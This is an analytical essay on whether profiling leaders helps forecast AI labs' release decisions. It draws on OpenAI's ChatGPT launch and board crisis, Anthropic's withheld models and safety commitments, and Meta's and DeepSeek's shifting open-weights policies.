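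OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A few weeks earlier, even someone with full access to Sam Altman, the chief executive, might have forecast that OpenAI would not release it. Altman and his colleagues had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025). They changed course in November, after the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a rush of activity across the industry.

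The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four of the staff involved, describes a team divided over when to launch. GPT-4 was already in development, so it made sense to wait and build the chatbot on the better model. Some people wanted a more polished product, especially after Meta took its Galactica bot offline for producing false research. Others, as the New York Times had reported, worried that competitors would release chatbots first.

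Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two of the researchers, say that Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, had the deciding vote. Schulman and Altman both wanted an early release because they thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. With two weeks left in November, Schulman chose the last day of the month for the release. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining time looking for security problems, which nobody had tested for yet.

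Competition helps explain the urgency, but colleagues who faced the same competitors wanted to wait. The convictions of Schulman and Altman therefore seem to have made a difference, though perhaps only of about four months, since a team that waited for GPT-4 might have launched a chatbot when that model came out in March 2023. Altman's reversal also suggests that his beliefs alone would have been a poor guide to his decisions, since he presumably believed in early release in October too, while the chatbot was shelved.

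An analyst could also easily have profiled only Altman and missed the colleague who picked the release date, because ChatGPT looked like the kind of minor product that a chief executive leaves to others. Business Insider reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it passed a million in five days.

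### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who joined the board in 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave this as one example of a longer pattern of Altman withholding information from the board and sometimes lying to it. Altman and Brockman were directors themselves, so her "we" must mean the directors from outside the company.

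Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, and his fellow director Larry Summers replied for OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. Business Insider reports that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Their account of the launch suggests why management might not have thought it worth mentioning, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the outside directors did not know about it.

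Toner repeated the claim in sworn testimony for the 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. She said she had not been surprised at the time because she was used to the board not being well informed. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, also report that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice.

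Zilis was not a neutral witness. Musk's lawyers called and represented her, and a lawyer for OpenAI mocked her for recalling messages she had earlier said she could not remember. But she had less reason than Toner to justify Altman's later dismissal, since she had texted Altman her support when he was fired. Two directors with different loyalties agree on the main fact, and OpenAI has disputed its importance in its published replies.

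After more than a year on the board with Altman, Toner had correctly learned not to expect advance notice of launches, but this gave her no way to forecast one. The people who could have named the date had set it or were working towards it, so they had inside information rather than insight into Altman's character. Working at the company didn't guarantee that information. Many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch when it happened, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023).

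### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, four directors removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* notes that the signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had put in Altman's place. Altman returned within a week, under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

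The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of its findings:

- The directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not drive the decision.
- They acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
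- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The directors expected to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise it.

The last finding is the most useful for judging how much close contact helps with prediction. These directors had worked with Altman and his staff for years, and one of them ran much of the research. They still failed to predict how the staff would react to Altman's removal, the biggest decision the board ever made. Sutskever voted for the removal and within days was asking for Altman's return, so he very likely didn't predict his own behaviour either.

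The review is limited evidence. OpenAI released only the summary, and the directors who commissioned the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Zilis testified that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. The summary does not mention ChatGPT, so it neither supports nor refutes Toner's account of the launch.

Insiders have since described Altman as dishonest. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms that he wrote a memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. DW reports that Altman rejected the charge in court, calling himself "an honest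 and trustworthy businessperson" and answering "I do not think so" when a lawyer asked if he had misled people in business.

A forecaster doesn't have to settle who is right. If Murati's description is accurate, a launch date that Altman gives to one colleague or investor is weak evidence until someone else has heard the same date. This helps a forecaster judge how far to trust Altman's statements, but it doesn't help when he has made none, as was the case before ChatGPT. Murati also said that after his return Altman was slow to decide and avoided controversial decisions, which fits badly with his push for an early launch in 2022. He may have changed, or she may be describing different kinds of decisions.

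### Who could decide

The board was formally OpenAI's highest authority in both episodes. McCauley testified that the directors were not confident they had enough information to make decisions, according to Courthouse News. A researcher and the chief executive decided to release ChatGPT, and the outside directors had no chance to object. Studying the directors' views on safety in October 2022 would therefore not have helped a forecaster predict the launch.

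The dismissal is a harder case because the board did use its authority. It dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last without the staff, who could leave for rival employers. By Hermann and Hermann's test, the board was therefore not the ultimate decision unit on who ran the company, and OpenAI in 2023 looked more like a coalition.

OpenAI's directors may no longer learn of launches from social media. In March 2024, the company added three directors, returned Altman to the board and set up new board committees. Its later rules for risky models give a board committee a formal role in overseeing release decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the directors now hear of launches early enough to stop one.

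### A changing list of people to profile

Around the end of September 2024, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information published a list of the researchers who now mattered at OpenAI. She had surveyed the company's rising researchers only about six weeks earlier, but a new round of departures made her redraw the list. She talked to current and former employees and to competitors, so she had much better sources than most forecasters do.

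In the same newsletter, Palazzolo told readers not to expect GPT-5 at OpenAI's developer event that day, because Romain Huet, the company's head of developer experience, had said in a public post that the event would bring no new models. That post was more useful for this forecast than the whole list of researchers.

Most of the people in the GPT-2 and ChatGPT episodes have since left:

| Person | Part in these events | What happened next |
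|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark | Co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement | Left to found Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Made the final call on ChatGPT | Left for Anthropic in 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement; voted to remove Altman | Left in 2024 to found his own AI company |
| Mira Murati | Replaced Altman for a few days | Left in September 2024 |
| Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | Voted to remove Altman | Left the board after his return |
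| Adam D'Angelo | Voted to remove Altman | Joined the new board |
| Sam Altman | Pushed for ChatGPT's early release | Still chief executive in December 2026 |

Safety staff have left too. Jan Leike, who had helped to refine ChatGPT's behaviour and jointly led a team on controlling very capable AI, went to Anthropic in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team. Rosie Campbell, another safety specialist, left at the end of that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. If that is right, the remaining staff will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders, which would make profiles that rely on them less informative.

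David Robinson, the latest prominent employee to leave, announced his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches and had overseen 12 of them. He said that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving employees. He must therefore have joined around the spring of 2023, some months after ChatGPT came out, so even he had not seen the decision to release it from inside. Few employees had been there longer, partly because others had left and partly because the company had grown, reaching roughly 2,000 employees by the end of 2024.

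Robinson wrote that OpenAI relies on trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when something goes wrong, and that it sprints from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

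Robinson's description implies that OpenAI would usually launch a model with a known safety problem and fix it afterwards, while the company's implies that it would sometimes wait. A forecaster could test the two descriptions by counting past delays, although OpenAI may have held back models that outsiders never heard about. Robinson presumably knew of many launches before the public did, because his team had to have the reports ready. That knowledge lost its value when he left, but his view of how the company usually decides may stay useful as long as the same people run it.

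## Anthropic: private assurances, withheld models and later launches

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI employees in 2021. As chief executive, he has published long essays on AI risk, given many interviews and privately explained the company's plans to investors. Analysts therefore have more material on him than on most heads of AI companies.

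### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it to the public. It later opened the first Claude only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Anthropic released Claude 2 to everyone on 11 July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out.

A profile written in early 2022 would probably have predicted that Amodei would hold Claude back. He had publicly supported releasing GPT-2 in stages, and he had left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first. But this correct prediction would be weak evidence that profiling works, because Altman, a very different leader, also planned to shelve OpenAI's chatbot that autumn, and nobody yet knew that millions of people wanted one.

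### Claude 3 and what Amodei told people in private

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and published test results that put its largest version ahead of GPT-4. Several people had believed Anthropic would not do this, including Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder who had invested in the company. He had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

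A writer who discussed the policy with Amodei at length in late October 2022 came away with the same impression. By this account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier to study their safety, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to go first, so that it could stay competitive without speeding up the race. Anthropic's early launches fitted this description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a 2023 paper that also contrasted Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's conduct.

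The critics argued that Anthropic had at least strongly implied that it would not push the frontier, and that it had benefited from that impression. They did not claim that it had signed a promise. They thought its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, quietly contradicted the impression by allowing the company to advance as long as its safety measures kept up. In their view, Anthropic had therefore misled people about a crucial part of its safety plan, whether or not Claude 3 moved the frontier.

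An Anthropic employee replied that they had studied the company's strategy before joining and had never concluded that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. The employee remembered a looser approach of thinking carefully about when to release and improving capabilities for the sake of safety work. The scaling policy had since made the strategy more definite. Others noted that Anthropic's only explicit commitments were in that policy, and doubted that anyone senior would have promised to stay behind rivals no matter what those rivals did. Some also thought Claude 3 had not meaningfully advanced the frontier, so even the assurance Moskovitz remembered had not been broken.

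Both sides could be right about what they heard. One participant guessed that Anthropic did intend, until about mid-2022, not to push the frontier, and changed its mind around the time ChatGPT set off a race. The writer talked with Amodei a month before ChatGPT came out, and people in the dispute were still asking when Moskovitz had talked with him. An analyst who recorded the assurance in a profile without its date would have underestimated the chance of the Claude 3 launch.

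The word "meaningfully" was also ambiguous. People who agreed that Claude 3 beat a year-old model by a modest margin still disagreed about whether it broke the assurance. A forecaster who gets a private statement like this should ask a question whose answer later events could contradict, such as whether the company will launch a model that outscores every public rival on named tests.

### The dropped pause commitment and Mythos Preview

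Anthropic's written commitments changed as well. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter, describes how the company replaced some numerical thresholds in the scaling policy with vaguer ones in October 2024. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

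The newsletter points out that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy, and that it raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pause. But its valuation was rising throughout the period, so any change would have come at a higher valuation than the last. Anthropic cited competition as the reason.

The commitment that Anthropic dropped in February concerned when to stop training, not who could use a finished model, so dropping it was weak evidence that the company would launch whatever it built. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that it publicly judged too risky for general release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

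Amodei's past conduct was a better guide, because he had supported withholding both GPT-2 and the first Claude. By Greenstein's standard, a profile should also have been especially useful here. But the forecaster would have needed to know how well Mythos could hack, and anyone who knew that might have expected almost any careful company to restrict the release.

### A forecast without a profile

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses no information about the people in charge to work out the best way to release a model like Mythos. It treats a release as a game between an AI company, a defender who fixes flaws in software, and an adversary who exploits them. The paper appeared in July, three months after Anthropic's decision.

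The company moves first. It can give the new model to the defender and the adversary at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both. The two then race on each software flaw for up to 48 weekly rounds. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch.

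Each attempt at a step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the player's AI model. With Mythos Preview, the weekly chance is 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, the chance is 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for writing an exploit. A step with a weekly chance of p takes 1/p weeks on average, and shipping takes one week. For a single flaw, ignoring the route through a shipped patch, the average times are:

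- Defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks
- Adversary with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks
- Adversary with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks

The adversary is ahead by about three weeks if both sides have Mythos, but the patch comes first on average if only the defender has it. The gap between the two sides' models therefore matters more to the defender than how good the models are.

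The company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every week it keeps the model from the adversary. One week of attacks on an unpatched flaw lowers the defender's welfare by 1 unit, and the penalty for a week's delay is 0.05. With two flaws, the company maximizes its payoff by giving defenders Mythos 24 weeks early. Compared with an immediate general release, this raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and incurs a penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

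Few of these inputs are measurements. The nine weeks come from industry data on how long companies take to fix flaws. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the success rates from benchmark results and each AI model's safety documentation. They had no public data on what delay costs a company, so they tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best length of early access was not obvious. Early access remained the best choice for Mythos at every cost they examined for that step.

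The five simulated experts disagreed somewhat. To see if this mattered, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success rates for each step from one model to the next, and solved the single-flaw game for each set.

| Step | Draws in which early access for defenders was best | Median length of early access | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | General release |
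| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | General release |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | General release |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | Restricted release |

The result for Mythos matches what Anthropic did, but it is not a prediction, because Landolt and colleagues knew the outcome and the simulated experts used documentation that Anthropic had published along with its decision. The method also favours early access at all four steps, while the developers chose it once. Landolt and colleagues do not claim that the shares are forecasts, but if they were, their average Brier score would be 0.53, worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Mythos has the highest share, but a random ranking of the four steps would also put it first one time in four.

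The game also makes the strong assumption that the people in charge of the company count the defender's losses as fully as the company's own. If they gave the defender's losses a third of that weight, the company would gain 1.16 from the 24 weeks of early access and lose 1.2. The game leaves out rival companies, which might launch something similar in the meantime. A profile is supposed to show how much a chief executive cares about harm to outsiders and how much they fear a competitor's launch.

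### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, about nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A US government order took it offline later that month.

Amodei's earlier decisions suggested that he would hold a model back for a while and then release something close to it, but they didn't suggest a date. Anthropic's business suggested that the wait would be short. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile that draws on more than two dozen interviews, noted that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling other companies access to its models. A company that depends on those sales can't easily withhold its best model. On 1 June, eight days before the launch, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidential draft papers for a sale of shares.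 The timing may be a coincidence, but a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market.

In an October post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Outsiders can roughly check the dates, but not the size of the lead.

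Five days before the Fable launch, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published a company report on AI that helps build AI. They wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the report stated that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The newsletter called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". The pledge was still useful to forecasters because it gave no reason to expect a delay to Fable 5.

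### A call to slow down, followed by launches

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models while safety work caught up. The following weeks were busy ones for Anthropic:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay |
| 19 September | Three sources say that Anthropic is considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
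| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its share prospectus |
| 9 November | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay and announces a delay |

A forecaster who relied on the essay to predict Anthropic's next launch would have been wrong within ten days. The anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) were much more useful. They seem to have had inside information about a plan, although they said the company was still considering it.

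The launch did not contradict what Amodei had written. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the essay's three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Someone who had distinguished that commitment from the collective action Amodei wanted would not have expected fewer launches from Anthropic that autumn.

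Amodei's other 2026 essays have the same limitation. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a wise but very slow tree that two hobbits try to rouse. A reader would rightly conclude that he would keep building models and asking governments to act faster. But the heads of rival labs kept building too, and the essays gave no dates.

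### The share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, differs from most essays as evidence because false statements in it carry legal penalties. Little other new information was available that week. When the L.A. Times asked for comment for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic declined, citing the "quiet period" rules for companies about to sell shares.

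In the section on risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a new frontier model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors.

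Five weeks later, Amodei announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay, presented to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership on safety. That is probably right, since the length and the concern about weights match.

Prospectuses are also biased. Lawyers list risks partly to protect the company, so a long list doesn't mean that its leaders expect them to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Amodei has the opposite incentive in an essay that asks for a slowdown, so a delay that appears in both documents is more credible than one that appears only in the essay. Tech Trenches, which is hostile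 to the company, accepts the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic did delay something.

Its cover pages also help identify the decision unit. A company jointly owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the founders' special vote begins to lapse if fewer than three of them remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days.

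Shareholders don't vote on launches, but these rules protect the people who decide on them from investors who might want faster launches. The rules leave more room for the leaders' own beliefs than most listed companies do. They also mean that Amodei is one of seven founders, so an analyst should profile the other six and the trustees too. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledged in the risk section that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

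### The steps of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced three restrictions. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt from the wait, which Amodei called an experiment.

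Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was not good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects.

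Before that day, the evidence about Amodei and Anthropic pointed in different directions:

| Evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Private talk, October 2022 | Anthropic would build frontier models but release weaker ones |
| Scaling policy, February 2026 | It no longer promised to pause on its own |
| Company report, June 2026 | It would pause only if rivals verifiably did so |
| First essay, September 2026 | It would admit outside evaluators and slow down together with others |
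| Prospectus, October 2026 | It had already delayed its next model by more than a month |

Only the prospectus pointed to a delay that Anthropic would make alone. It described a decision already made, so readers could use it without judging Amodei's character. Even so, it was easy to underrate. Mowshowitz read the whole document closely and still concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. None of the five sources pointed to the pause in general releases or the 14-day wait.

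Critics doubt that the delay matters much. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that the products Anthropic was selling that quarter came out on schedule. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

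Amodei answers that six weeks is a substantial delay when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though he admits mistakes. The outside evaluators could in principle check the dates, if Anthropic gives them enough access.

A profile based more on Amodei's decisions than his words would have been fairly accurate here. He backed delays to GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos, and each ended within about a year. It was therefore quite likely that Anthropic would at some point delay a release alone for a limited time, but not that it would pause indefinitely. However, this pattern is easy to find in hindsight if one leaves out Claude 3 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched without any comparable public delay.

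The pause in general releases is a fairer test, because in early December 2026 nobody outside the company knows when it will end. The date when Anthropic next offers the public a model more capable than Fable 5.2 would make a better forecasting question than the start of pretraining, because outsiders can observe only the release. The gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 suggests a wait of about two months, but that is a single precedent, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares.

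## Meta and DeepSeek: two founders' stated commitment to open weights

In his essays, Amodei rarely says what form Anthropic's next release will take. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek have been more specific, since both have argued publicly for open weights. Each controls his company, so his views should carry more weight in a forecast than those of a chief executive whom a board can dismiss. Both usually call this "open source", although their companies rarely publish the training data.

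### Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He argued, partly on principle, that open models would spread the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from holding all the power, and be safer because more people could examine them.

His other reasons concerned Meta's interests. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a rival's closed platform again. He hoped that outside developers would improve Llama and make it an industry standard. He also argued that giving Llama away would do Meta little harm, because Meta did not sell access to its models and competition was so close that opening any one of them would not give away a massive advantage.

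A reader could have treated those last two points as conditions. The case for openness would weaken if Meta began to sell access or came to value a short lead more highly. Zuckerberg had already explicitly stated a third condition in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything and would keep a model closed if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

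According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), sceptics thought Meta favoured openness because it had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a powerful free model.

Meta was also less open in practice than the letter suggested. A month before the letter, it had published parts of Chameleon, a family of models that handle images and text, under a research-only licence (Meta, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, 2024). It held back the part that generates images because "risks remain", according to The Hindu's *Meta announces launch of 4 new AI models for multi-modal, multi-media results*.

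### Meta's releases since the letter

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| Mid-2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access |
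| July 2026 | Muse Image and a preview of Muse Video | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Meta licence with a revenue limit |

The Llama licence allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence with very few conditions.

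Zuckerberg gave the first clear warning on 30 July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. This matched the condition he had given Patel. Bellan (2025) noticed the change of wording at once in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

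Other things had changed at Meta by then. Critics alleged that it had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta also offered new staff pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

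Wang's lab launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept the weights private. The Decoder calls it Meta's first AI model without open weights, although Meta had never released Chameleon's image generator either. With version 1.1, Meta began selling access to its models for the first time, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, so one of the conditions from 2024 no longer held.

That change came too late to serve as a warning, because Meta had already closed Muse Spark when it began charging for access. Rising costs were visible earlier. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta's capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year before, and that free cash flow was only $784 million. This would give Meta more reason to earn money from its models, though this is an inference from the accounts, not a reason Meta gave.

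On the day Muse Spark came out in April, Zuckerberg also wrote that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports. Many observers gave this little weight. In July, Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* treated the closed image and video models as part of a lasting pivot. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights and promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Taking Zuckerberg's remark literally would have produced a better forecast than extrapolating from the latest launches.

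### The return to open weights

Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. He restated his principles in stronger terms and argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". PPC Land points out that "some" and "soon" left the company a lot of freedom over which models to release and when.

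In the same essay he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. Two years earlier he had argued that opening a model gave away little. His principles had stayed the same, but he now thought Meta gave up more by following them.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* says Meta returned to open weights because the cost of running AI had surged and business customers wanted more control over their models. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, about nine weeks after the promise. Its licence requires a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

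This limit protects Meta's own paid service from companies that might host the model more cheaply. Muse Glimmer, which is smaller and competes less with that service, has no such limit. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model had passed the company's release criteria. Safety doesn't explain a limit based on a customer's revenue, though it could explain a delay.

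The essay also announced that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is still a founder-controlled company, so outsiders won't know how much this change matters until the directors object to a launch he wants.

### Liang's reasons

Liang made his fortune with a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and used its money to start DeepSeek in 2023. In his first public interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023, translated on gwern.net), he said he wanted even small app developers to have cheap access to large models, instead of leaving the technology to a few companies.

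He gave a fuller account in July 2024, the same month as Zuckerberg's letter, telling Yu, a journalist at the same outlet, that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract researchers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which includes a translation of the interview, described the company as committed to opening all its models and having no plans to raise money.

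His most detailed statement comes from the record of a four-hour meeting with investors, which was leaked in July 2026. In *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's strongest models would most likely stay open. He saw no conflict between this and making money, because few other companies could run the models as cheaply as DeepSeek. He thought AI might come to account for 10% of the economy, and that a company that tried to keep all of that for itself would fail.

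Lin (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, adds that Liang called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. Liang also promised not to publish a weaker model than the one DeepSeek runs itself. He said the company gives up income but gains staff pride, cohesion and goodwill in return.

These remarks are conditional too. "Most likely" is weaker than what he said in 2024, and a strategy that suits a company of one size may not suit it after it grows. DeepSeek was growing quickly. It raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, completed in June 2026, and planned to list its shares in 2027.

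### DeepSeek's releases

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | V2.5 | Open weights, DeepSeek licence |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite | Preview on DeepSeek's website |
| December 2024 | V3 | Open weights, DeepSeek licence |
| January 2025 | R1 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Open weights, MIT licence |
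| December 2025 | V3.2 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| April 2026 | V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | Open weights, MIT licence |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Open weights, MIT licence |
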